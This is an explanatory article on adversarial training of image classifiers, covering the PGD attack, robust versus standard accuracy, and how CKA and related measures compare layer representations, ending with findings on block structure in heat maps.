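# Comparing the Representations of Adversarially Trained and Standard Vision Models

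## Adversarial training and the question of what it changes

Adversarial training is a way to make image classifiers resist small malicious changes to their inputs. An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "horse" or "truck". Someone who knows the network's weights can usually make it return a wrong label by changing the picture too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial training reduces this weakness by adding such altered pictures to the training data, but it also somewhat lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. Researchers can measure both effects from the labels alone, but they need other tools to study how the training changes the network's internal features, which are the activity in the layers between picture and label. Two findings around 2019 made researchers want to study those changes.

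### Adversarial examples and the limits on them

An *adversarial example* is an input changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a network misclassifies it. The limit is needed because an attacker without one could replace a picture of a horse with a picture of a truck, and "truck" would then be the correct label. The *threat model* defines the kind of change the attacker may make, and the *perturbation budget*, written ε, is the largest change allowed.

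The ℓ∞ ("ell-infinity") threat model limits how much an attacker can change each pixel value. A digital colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, each a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide these values by 255 before giving them to a network, so a budget of ε = 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every value at once by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the full range. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 such values.

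The ℓ2 threat model instead limits the overall length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The usual CIFAR-10 budget is 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. An attacker can spread this evenly, changing each of the 3,072 numbers by about 2.3 levels, or change a single number by half its range. An ℓ∞ attack that shifts every number by the full 8 levels has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget, so the two standard settings differ in severity as well as in how the change can be distributed.

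Researchers chose these budgets so that the true label should survive the change, and mostly it does. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed human participants adversarial CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that about one attacked image in ten no longer fits its original label. A classifier with human eyesight would therefore score around 90% under attack, which makes 90% a better benchmark than 100%.

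### The training objective and one step of the attack

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L(θ, x, y) is large when the network gives the correct label y of image x a low probability. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put a maximum inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

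Here D is the distribution of labelled images and S is the set of changes that the threat model allows. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the change δ that raises the loss most while the weights stay fixed. The trainer adjusts the weights in the outer minimization to make the loss under that change as small as possible.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), a short run of steps of the form

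$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small change would increase the loss. PGD keeps only the sign of the gradient, moves every value by a fixed step α in that direction, and then applies the projection Π, which for an ℓ∞ budget clips any value that has left its allowed range. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2 levels each within a budget of 8, from a random starting point. A pixel value of 100, for example, may end anywhere from 92 to 108. Suppose the random start puts it at 105 and the gradient there is positive. The first step takes it to 107. If the sign is positive again, the second step takes it to 109 and the projection clips it to 108. If the sign then flips because the other 3,071 values have also moved, the third step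 takes it to 106.

After the last step, the training program computes the loss on the altered image and updates the weights as it would for any other image. The weights have changed by the time the same image comes up again, so PGD has to attack it again. This makes the method slow. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training iteration with ten PGD steps, a common choice on CIFAR-10, takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Shortcuts tend to fail. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on examples made with a single large step, the networks overfitted to those examples and had no resistance to PGD. Small networks failed differently, predicting the same class for every image. A network apparently needs more capacity to classify robustly than to classify at all, which was an early hint that something inside it has to change.

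Three names come up constantly in this field:

- TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, is a variant of adversarial training whose loss has one term for accuracy on the unmodified image, another that penalises any difference between the outputs for the image and for its attacked version, and a weight that sets the balance between them.
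- AutoAttack, from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), is a fixed battery of four attacks with no settings to tune.
- RobustBench, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) described in *RobustBench*, is a public leaderboard and model collection that scores classifiers with AutoAttack under fixed budgets.

Any such score is an upper bound on the model's robustness, because an image counts as safe when the attacks tried on it fail, and a better attack might still succeed.

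### What robustness costs

A classifier's *clean accuracy* is the share of images it classifies correctly without an attack, and its *robust accuracy* is the share it classifies correctly under attack. *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities* (Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) reports both for two WRN-28-10 networks, one trained normally and the other adversarially with ten-step PGD at ε = 8/255. WRN-28-10 is a convolutional network 28 layers deep and ten times as wide as the basic design.

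| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | Clean, training images | Clean, test images | Under attack, training images | Under attack, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 100.0% | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Robust network | 100.0% | 87.6% | 98.2% | 44.2% |

The literature calls the second network "robust" because of its training, although it misclassifies more than half of the attacked test images. A difference of a few points from its 44.2% means little, because Cianfarani and colleagues list 46.3% and 48.9% in their appendix for networks of the same design and budget.

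The gap between 98.2% and 44.2% is more striking. The robust network has nearly memorised how to withstand attacks on its training images, but much of that robustness does not carry over to new ones. A gap this wide is associated with *robust overfitting*. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) describes this as a fall in test robustness during training while the training loss keeps dropping and clean accuracy holds steady, so tracking clean accuracy alone will not reveal it.

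The loss of 7.3 points in clean accuracy is typical. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared RobustBench models with standard networks and found an average loss of 7.9 points across the 41 CIFAR-10 models that had a standard counterpart with exactly the same architecture. Robust accuracy has risen considerably since 2022. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's compilation scores 93.6% clean and 75.28% under AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, which reaches 74% robust accuracy, was trained on 300 million synthetic images. Most layer-by-layer comparisons of robust and standard networks date from 2022 and 2023 and used networks with robust accuracy closer to 44%, so their findings need to be rechecked before anyone applies them to the strongest models.

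### What a layer holds, and why neurons do not pair up

Accuracy measures only the final output. To study the inside of the network, a researcher feeds n images through it and records the activations of one layer. These activations form the layer's *representation* of those images, a matrix with one row per image and one column per neuron.

Comparing two networks column by column, neuron 17 against neuron 17, can fail even when they compute exactly the same function, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping neurons 17 and 40 of a layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, swaps two columns of the matrix but leaves every output of the network unchanged. A layer with 640 channels, the width of the last stage of a WRN-28-10, has 640! such orderings (a number with more than 1,500 digits), and the random weights at the start of training determine which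 one a network ends up with. Reordering the columns helps only partly, because one network may represent in a single neuron what another spreads over several, and layers of different widths have no one-to-one pairing.

The rows do correspond, because both networks received the same images. A usable measure can therefore test whether images that are close together in one layer are also close in the other. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), the measure used in most of these studies, does roughly this.

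### Two findings from 2019

The suspicion that adversarial training changes what a network represents, and does more than push its decisions away from the borderline, came largely from one group at MIT. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, started from a definition. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

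$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is *robustly* useful if some correlation remains after an attacker has done the worst the threat model allows:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images, but an attacker can remove or reverse its correlation with the label. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so on this account a standard network learns both robust and non-robust features. An adversarial example is then an image in which an attacker has flipped the non-robust features, and adversarial training keeps a network from relying on them.

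In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues chose a random new class for each training image, perturbed the image slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, the resulting dataset looks like ordinary photographs with random labels. A new network trained on it scored 63.3% on the original, correctly labelled CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, a fixed rule determined the new class from the old one, so the visible content of the images consistently indicated the wrong class. The network still reached 43.7%. The small perturbations evidently carried real information about the classes. In a companion experiment, the group rebuilt the training images to keep only the features represented in the last hidden layer of a robust network. Normal training on these images produced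 a network with some robustness.

Later work has qualified this account in two ways. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether non-robust features are useful outside supervised classification. They built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 by the same procedure and trained on each with four methods, including diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. Across the four methods, features learned from the robust version kept at least 79% of the accuracy obtained with ordinary images, while those learned from the non-robust version kept as little as 31%. Non-robust features therefore seem more like shortcuts specific to supervised classification than general properties of images.

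The other correction concerns the rebuilt "robust" images. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated that experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Normal training on the images gave 2.0% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They attribute the shortfall to non-robust features that survive in the rebuilt images. They also found that many small-budget attacks exploit weaknesses specific to one network and barely affect retrained copies of it, and that adversarial training protects against these attacks too. Filtering features is therefore probably only part of what adversarial training does. Because training on the images reproduced so little of the robustness, the next step is to examine the network itself.

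In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) compared the last hidden layer of standard and robust ResNet-50 networks. The robust networks were trained against ℓ2 attacks on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and on a subset of it. They adjusted one image until its representation nearly matched that of a second, different image. With a standard network, the adjusted image usually still looked like the original, so two visibly unrelated pictures could have almost the same representation. With a robust network, the adjusted image recognisably resembled the second image, even when that image belonged to a class absent from training. In *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021) trained a simple generator to reconstruct pictures from robust representations, and it did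 so better than a generator trained the same way on standard ones.

This is good evidence that the last hidden layers of the two kinds of network differ, and that the robust one is closer to human perception. But it covers only one layer, and much of it rests on looking at pictures. Engstrom and colleagues left open whether the difference begins in the first few layers or only near the output, and how large it is at each depth. They also did not test whether robust networks trained separately, perhaps with different architectures or against different attacks, resemble one another more than standard networks do. Researchers could answer all of these questions with a similarity measure that returns a number for any pair of layers.

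## How the similarity of two layers is measured

Neuroscientists faced the matching problem before machine-learning researchers did. Some record single cells, some scan small cubes of brain tissue, and others simulate vision on a computer, but nobody can say which cell corresponds to which cube or simulated unit. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) proposed a method that doesn't need this correspondence. Researchers make a table for each system of the distances between its responses to different stimuli, then compare the tables.

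*Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes how to compare two systems, such as a brain region and a model. Researchers record the activity pattern that each stimulus evokes in each system. For every pair of stimuli, they compute how different the two patterns are, for example as 1 minus their correlation. They then correlate one system's table of differences with the other's. Six pictures form 15 pairs, so the comparison uses 15 numbers from each system, however many cells or units it has.

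CKA applies the same idea to network layers, using dot products instead of distances. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues introduced it for this purpose in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019).

### Building CKA step by step

Let X be the representation of n images in a layer with p₁ neurons, and Y the representation of the same images in another layer with p₂ neurons.

The first step is centring, which subtracts from each column its mean over the images. Many layers output only positive numbers, so without centring every image would seem to resemble every other.

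The next step is to compute the Gram matrix of each layer, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Both matrices are n by n, whatever the widths of the layers. Entry (i, j) of K is the dot product of rows i and j of X. It is large and positive when images i and j shift the neurons' activations away from their averages in the same directions, and negative when they shift them in opposite directions.

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) then measures how well the two Gram matrices agree:

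$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)=\frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH),\qquad H=I-\tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$$

The matrix H centres the columns and has no effect if they already have mean zero. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Here it equals the sum of the products of matching entries in the two centred Gram matrices. HSIC began as a statistical test of whether two sets of variables are independent. With plain dot products it detects only linear relationships.

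HSIC grows when activations grow, so the last step divides that out:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{s_K\,s_L},\qquad s_K=\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)},\quad s_L=\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}$$

The result lies between 0 and 1. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the cosine of the angle between the two centred Gram matrices, each treated as a single list of numbers. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a study of how far separately trained models agree, uses the same definition.

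Many papers give a different-looking formula. For centred X and Y,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where the Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This version compares neurons with neurons: each entry of YᵀX is the dot product of one column of Y with one column of X. The two formulas agree because a trace does not change when the last factor of a product moves to the front:

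$$\mathrm{tr}(KL)=\mathrm{tr}(XX^{\top}YY^{\top})=\mathrm{tr}(Y^{\top}XX^{\top}Y)=\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2$$

The same step turns tr(KK) into ‖XᵀX‖²_F, and the factors of (n−1)² cancel. Adding up the agreement over all pairs of images therefore gives the same total as adding up the squared dot products over all pairs of neurons, so researchers can use whichever form takes less computation. The first stage of a WRN-28-10, the network in the accuracy table above, has 160 channels at full 32-by-32 resolution, or 163,840 activations per image. For the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, a Gram matrix has 100 million entries, while XᵀX for that layer has about 27 billion.

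Williams (2025) showed in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* that the two methods become equivalent once the distance tables are centred, for both linear and nonlinear variants. The squared distance between images i and j is K_ii + K_jj − 2K_ij, where K is the Gram matrix. Centring a table of these distances removes the first two terms and leaves −2 times the centred Gram matrix.

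Kornblith and colleagues also tested a nonlinear variant, which replaces the dot product with the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/2σ²). This kernel falls from 1 towards 0 as two images move apart, and a small σ gives more weight to close pairs. The two versions gave similar results in most of their experiments, so "CKA" without a qualifier usually means linear CKA.

### A worked example

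Take four images: a horse on a light background, a horse on a dark background, a truck on a light background and a truck on a dark background. Feature a separates horses from trucks and has the values (1, 1, −1, −1). Feature b separates light from dark backgrounds and has the values (1, −1, 1, −1). Layer X has two neurons, one for each feature. Layer Y has a single neuron, for a. All columns already have mean zero, and the Gram matrices are

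$$K=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&0&-2\\0&2&-2&0\\0&-2&2&0\\-2&0&0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad L=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&-1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\-1&-1&1&1\\-1&-1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

In Y the two horses are identical (entry 1, the same as each horse with itself). In X they share the animal but differ in background, and the two cancel to 0. Multiplying the matrices entry by entry and adding up gives 16. The norms are √32 = 4√2 for K and 4 for L, so

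$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{16}{4\sqrt2\cdot 4}\approx 0.71$$

The neuron-by-neuron formula gives the same answer. YᵀX is (4, 0), because the dot product of a with itself is 4 and with b is 0. Its squared norm is again 16.

Tripling feature a in X changes the first row of K to (10, 8, −8, −10), which is close to a multiple of the first row of L. The numerator rises to 144, the norm of K to √1312 ≈ 36.2, and CKA to 144/(36.2 · 4) ≈ 0.99. This is almost the score the two layers would get if they held exactly the same information, even though X still holds the background feature at its old strength and a later layer could easily extract it.

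### What leaves the score unchanged

Rotating a representation does not change CKA. If U is an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, a reflection or a combination of them), then (XU)(XU)ᵀ = XUUᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, so the Gram matrix does not change. Reordering the neurons is a special case, so CKA solves the matching problem described in the previous section. Normalisation cancels any constant scaling of the activations, and centring removes any constant shift.

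Stretching some directions more than others does change the score. For example, tripling a moved CKA from 0.71 to 0.99. More generally, CKA is not invariant to arbitrary invertible linear maps, which multiply X by a matrix A that another matrix can undo.

Whether a measure should ignore such maps is debatable. One argument for ignoring them is that the next layer multiplies X by its weights W, so replacing W with A⁻¹W exactly cancels the change. The network then computes the same function as before, so one could say that the representation has not changed. Kornblith and colleagues acknowledged this argument but rejected its conclusion for three reasons.

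A theorem limits the measures that ignore invertible linear maps. If a layer has at least as many neurons as there are images, and the images' activation vectors are linearly independent, every such measure gives the same score for any such layer. An invertible linear map can turn these n activation vectors into any other n linearly independent vectors, so the measure cannot distinguish between these layers. This often happens in convolutional networks. The first stage of a WRN-28-10 has 163,840 activations, more than the 50,000 training images or 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10.

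They also argue from how networks train that a measure should take the scale of each direction into account. Gradient descent learns faster along directions in which the activations vary a lot, so stretching a direction changes what the following layers learn, even though they could in principle undo it. Networks trained from different random starting weights also develop similar high-variance directions, so the scale of a direction is reproducible, and a measure that ignores it discards information.

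Kornblith and colleagues supported this with a test. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. For each layer of one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another copy, which should be the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 22.2% for HSIC without the final normalisation and between 1.4% and 15.1% for measures based on canonical correlation analysis, which the next part defines.

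The gap is large, but it appeared in only one architecture. In Transformers, where all layers have the same width, every measure tested did reasonably well. The test also shows only that CKA can distinguish layers at different depths within one kind of network, not whether a CKA score of 0.8 rather than 0.6 between a robust and a standard network reflects a meaningful difference.

### Why high-variance directions dominate

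The example can be restated in terms of principal components. These are orthogonal directions of variation across the images, ordered by how much of the layer's variance each one explains. Write u_X^i for the i-th principal component of X, as a unit-length list with one value per image, and λ_X^i for the corresponding eigenvalue of XXᵀ, which is proportional to the variance it explains. Kornblith and colleagues showed that linear CKA equals

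$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\lambda_X^i\,\lambda_Y^j\,\langle u_X^i,u_Y^j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_X^i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda_Y^j)^2}}$$

The squared dot product ⟨u_X^i, u_Y^j⟩² is 1 when two components order and space the images identically and 0 when they are uncorrelated. Its weight in the similarity score is proportional to the product of the two components' eigenvalues.

In the original layer X, a and b each have eigenvalue 4. Layer Y has one component, a, also with eigenvalue 4. Only the pair (a, a) matches, so the similarity is 4·4/(√32 · 4) ≈ 0.71. Tripling a in X multiplies its eigenvalue by nine, to 36, while b stays at 4. Feature b then accounts for 10% of the layer's variance but only about 1% of the sum of squared eigenvalues used in the denominator (16 out of 1,312).

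This weighting can hide important differences between robust and standard networks. Suppose adversarial training mainly removed features that a standard network uses for classification but stores in low-variance directions. CKA between the two networks could then stay close to 1 even though they differed in the features an attacker exploits. A low score is easier to interpret because it implies that the highest-variance directions differ, though a few extreme images can also cause this.

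Two layers can also share only a few strong directions. Kornblith and colleagues found that two separately trained CIFAR-10 networks shared a subspace of roughly ten dimensions in the layer just before the output, matching the number of classes. High CKA near the output may therefore reflect little more than the fact that both networks separate the same ten classes.

### Other measures

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for the combination of neurons in X and the combination of neurons in Y that correlate most strongly across the images. It then looks for the next best pair, uncorrelated with those already found, and continues until the narrower layer has no directions left. With ρᵢ for the i-th of these correlations and p₁ for the width of the narrower layer, the usual summaries are

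$$\bar\rho_{\mathrm{CCA}}=\frac{1}{p_1}\sum_{i=1}^{p_1}\rho_i,\qquad R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}}=\frac{1}{p_1}\sum_{i=1}^{p_1}\rho_i^2=\frac{1}{p_1}\sum_i\sum_j\langle u_X^i,u_Y^j\rangle^2$$

The last expression is the numerator of CKA without the eigenvalues. CCA is therefore unchanged by any invertible linear map and depends only on which directions a layer contains. A noise direction with little variance counts as much as the direction that separates horses from trucks.

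Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) reduces the influence of noise. It keeps only the top principal components of each layer, enough to explain a chosen share of the variance (typically 99%), and applies CCA to what remains:

$$\mathrm{SVCCA}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\rho_i$$

where the ρᵢ are now the correlations between the reduced layers, and r is how many there are. Components above the cut still count equally, so the score can jump when a component crosses it.

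*Orthogonal Procrustes* asks how closely a rotation or reflection Q can lay one cloud of points over the other:

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q^{\top}Q=I}\lVert XQ-Y\rVert_F=\sqrt{\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_*}$$

The nuclear norm ‖·‖_* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, applied the Procrustes distance d to robust networks. They centred both matrices, scaled each to norm 1, padded the narrower one with zero columns and reported (2 − d)/2 as a similarity. After that scaling d cannot exceed √2, so two layers with nothing in common score about 0.29 rather than 0, and the values are not directly comparable with CKA. Unlike CKA, Procrustes gives a true distance, so the distance between two layers is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third.

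These measures give different results when a third feature is added to the four-image example. Feature c, with values (1, −1, −1, 1), records whether the animal or truck faces left or right. One layer now holds a and b and the other holds a and c, so they share only a.

| Strength of the features | Linear CKA | CCA, and SVCCA at 99% | Procrustes similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
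| Shared feature tripled | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Unshared features tripled | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

CCA gives 0.50 throughout, because one of two directions matches. CKA rises from almost 0 when the shared feature carries 10% of the variance to almost 1 when it carries 90%, because CKA weights features by the square of their share of the variance. Procrustes changes in the same direction but less, because it uses the share itself. The three methods measure different things, so none is the correct one, and their results differ most when a few directions carry most of the variance.

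CKA and Procrustes use all pairs of images, including pairs that have nothing to do with each other. Nearest-neighbour measures use only close pairs. If N_k(i; X) is the set of the k images closest to image i in layer X, then Jaccard similarity is

$$J(X,Y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k(i;X)\cap N_k(i;Y)|}{|N_k(i;X)\cup N_k(i;Y)|}$$

Klabunde and colleagues set k to 10 and found neighbours by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two activation vectors. If an image keeps five of its ten neighbours from one layer to the other, the two sets together contain 15 different images, and the image contributes 5/15, or a third. A related measure, mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap, divides by k instead, which gives one half. Both measures depend only on which images are nearest to each image, so moving a distant group of images twice as far away changes neither, although it could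 change CKA considerably.

CKNNA, short for centred kernel nearest-neighbour alignment, lies between the two approaches. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), a study of whether large models converge on one way of representing the world, introduced it after CKA had shown only weak agreement between models. The objection there was that CKA is too strict: two good models need not agree on exactly how dissimilar an orange is from Bill Gates. CKNNA therefore keeps only pairs that are neighbours in both layers. In the notation of *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025), lightly adapted,

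$$\mathrm{Align}(K,L)=\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\alpha_{ij}\,\bar K_{ij}\,\bar L_{ij},\qquad \mathrm{CKNNA}(K,L)=\frac{\mathrm{Align}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Align}(K,K)\,\mathrm{Align}(L,L)}}$$

Here K̄ and L̄ are centred Gram matrices, and αᵢⱼ is 1 if j is a different image from i and is among i's k nearest neighbours in both layers, and 0 otherwise. As k approaches n, the mask α removes only the comparison of each image with itself, and CKNNA becomes nearly identical to CKA. At small k it behaves like neighbour overlap, except that it also takes into account how similar the images in each shared pair are.

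Work on diffusion models often uses CKNNA. *Representation Alignment for Generation* (2024), for example, computes it with k = 10 on 10,000 ImageNet images, so for each image, at most 10 of the 9,999 others count towards the score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) uses a slightly different definition from the original, applying the mask before centring rather than after. CKNNA values from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

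Representation topology divergence compares the clusters and loops that images form in two layers. In each layer, it links every pair of images closer than some threshold, then gradually raises the threshold. As it rises, separate clusters merge, and loops form and fill in. The measure records where this process differs between the layers, assigns each difference a strength and adds the strengths up. The total is 0 when the structures agree and has no upper limit, so researchers can use it to compare trends but cannot call a single value high or low.

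All of these measures compare two given sets of activations. Researchers separately test whether one network's later layers could work with another's features by joining the two networks, which is called stitching. A score called STIR measures whether two networks ignore the same changes to an image.

### CKA in small batches

Computing CKA on a whole test set requires keeping every activation in memory. For the first-stage WRN-28-10 layer above, 10,000 images at four bytes per number come to about 6.6 gigabytes, and a full comparison involves dozens of layers in each network. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, solved this with *minibatch CKA*. They run a few hundred images at a time through the networks, compute HSIC for each batch, and average before dividing:

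$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\mathrm{minibatch}}=\frac{\frac1m\sum_{t=1}^{m}\mathrm{HSIC}_1(K_t,L_t)}{\sqrt{\frac1m\sum_{t=1}^{m}\mathrm{HSIC}_1(K_t,K_t)}\,\sqrt{\frac1m\sum_{t=1}^{m}\mathrm{HSIC}_1(L_t,L_t)}}$$

K_t and L_t are the Gram matrices for batch t, and m is the number of batches. Small batches would inflate the ordinary HSIC because every image resembles itself in both layers. The diagonals of the two Gram matrices therefore always match, and they dominate when the layer is wide and the batch has few images. Two layers of unrelated random noise, with 256 neurons each, would score about 0.5 on a batch of 256 images. Gröger and colleagues show that this chance level rises with the width of the layers relative to the number of images.

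Nguyen and colleagues therefore used an unbiased estimator, which sets the diagonals to zero. With K̃ and L̃ for the resulting matrices and n for the batch size,

$$\mathrm{HSIC}_1(K,L)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^{\top}\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^{\top}\tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^{\top}\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1\right]$$

The first term adds up the agreement over pairs of different images, and the other two handle the centring. This estimator averages 0 for unrelated layers, so individual scores can be slightly negative. Nguyen and colleagues proved that the minibatch score converges to the value for the whole dataset taken as a single batch. They used batches of 256 and went through the test set ten times.

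### Reading a heat map

Studies usually present CKA scores as a heat map, a grid in which the colour of each cell shows the score for one pair of layers. Both axes run from the input to the output. When a network is compared with itself, the diagonal is 1 by definition and the grid is symmetric about it. Neither holds when the axes belong to different networks. A bright diagonal then means that layers at the same depth resemble each other more than layers at different depths. Many studies include the output of every intermediate operation as well as the convolutions, so the axes often have far more entries than the network's nominal depth.

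Some patterns in the heat map come from the network's architecture rather than its training. In residual networks (ResNets), shortcut connections carry a layer's input past a few operations and add it back to their output. Representations taken just after these additions resemble one another more than they resemble those taken between the bypassed operations, so the heat map looks like a checkerboard.

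A large bright square marks a *block structure*, a run of consecutive layers whose representations are highly similar to one another and unlike those of the other layers. Nguyen and colleagues found it in networks that are very wide or deep relative to the amount of training data, including narrower networks trained on fewer images. Deleting some layers inside the block barely reduced accuracy, so the similarity partly reflects layers that contribute little.

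Decomposing CKA by principal components shows why the block is bright. In layers inside the block, the first component explains most of the variance, so CKA between two such layers reduces to the squared dot product of their first components, ⟨u_X^1, u_Y^1⟩². Each layer passes that component on to the next, so every pair of layers in the block scores high. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the component from the activations, the block nearly disappeared.

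A small number of images can create such a component. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, examined the test images that lay furthest along it. In one ResNet-164 trained on CIFAR-10, these images had blue backgrounds. In a second copy, trained from different starting weights, they had white backgrounds. The blocks of separately trained copies did not resemble each other. Leaving the most extreme 10% of the images out of the CKA calculation removed the block in all three copies examined. In one copy, leaving out 1% was enough, which is 100 of the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set.

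## Comparisons on ordinary images, layer by layer and over training

The simplest way to compare a robust network with a standard one is to show both the same unmodified images. Researchers use the resulting CKA scores to see how adversarial training changes a network's heat map, and to compare the layers of a robust network directly with those of a standard one. The most visible change in the heat maps is in the block structure, so it helps to know first what makes a block appear or disappear in standard networks.

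### When standard networks have a block structure

Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 with depths from 14 to 164 layers and widths up to ten times that of the basic design. A block appeared in networks that were large enough relative to their training data, mostly in the last two of the three stages. It also appeared in networks without shortcut connections, so the shortcuts do not cause it.

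The same study tested what the layers inside a block contribute, using *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict the label from the activations of a single layer. Probe accuracy rose steadily from layer to layer in networks without a block, but hardly improved inside the block in networks that had one. Some of these layers can also be deleted with little loss of accuracy. Together, these findings suggest that a large standard network has more layers than it needs.

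In their 2022 follow-up, Nguyen and colleagues examined the few images that create a block. These images lie orders of magnitude further along the first principal component than the median image, and they produce unusually large activations. To check that their shared background colour was responsible, the group replaced every pixel in each image with its top-left pixel. In the network where these images had blue backgrounds, a plain blue square produced even larger activations than the original photograph, while a plain white square produced much smaller ones. The network where they had white backgrounds showed the reverse.

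Several changes to training weaken or remove the block:

- Randomly altering the colours of the training images weakened it.
- A penalty on any layer whose first component explained more than 20% of the variance removed it, with no loss of accuracy and small gains on CIFAR-100.
- Shake-Shake regularisation, which randomly mixes the outputs of parallel branches, removed it in networks of every size tested.
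- Starting from a pretrained network, or using smaller batches, generally weakened it.

A network can therefore lose its block without becoming less accurate. Adversarial training also alters the training images and acts as a strong regulariser, so it may plausibly weaken the block for similar reasons.

### What adversarial training does to the heat map

Cianfarani and colleagues (2022) made the most detailed comparison. They trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, and ResNet-50s with ε = 4/255 on two ten-class subsets of ImageNet, ImageNette (classes that are easy to tell apart) and ImageWoof (dog breeds). They computed minibatch CKA in batches of 1,024 images, with three passes over the data. They included every convolution, pooling, activation and normalisation layer, about 80 in a WRN-28-10 and about 120 in a ResNet-50.

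On all three datasets, adversarial training almost erased the block structure without making the layers more distinct from one another. Similarity spread across the whole map, and even layers far apart in the network now had high scores. SVCCA and Procrustes showed the same trend on ResNet-18 networks. TRADES and ordinary PGD training gave very similar results on a WRN-28-5. The group also examined seven RobustBench networks with different training methods and architectures, and none had as strong a block as a standard network. One was a WRN-70-16, far larger than the networks in the main experiments.

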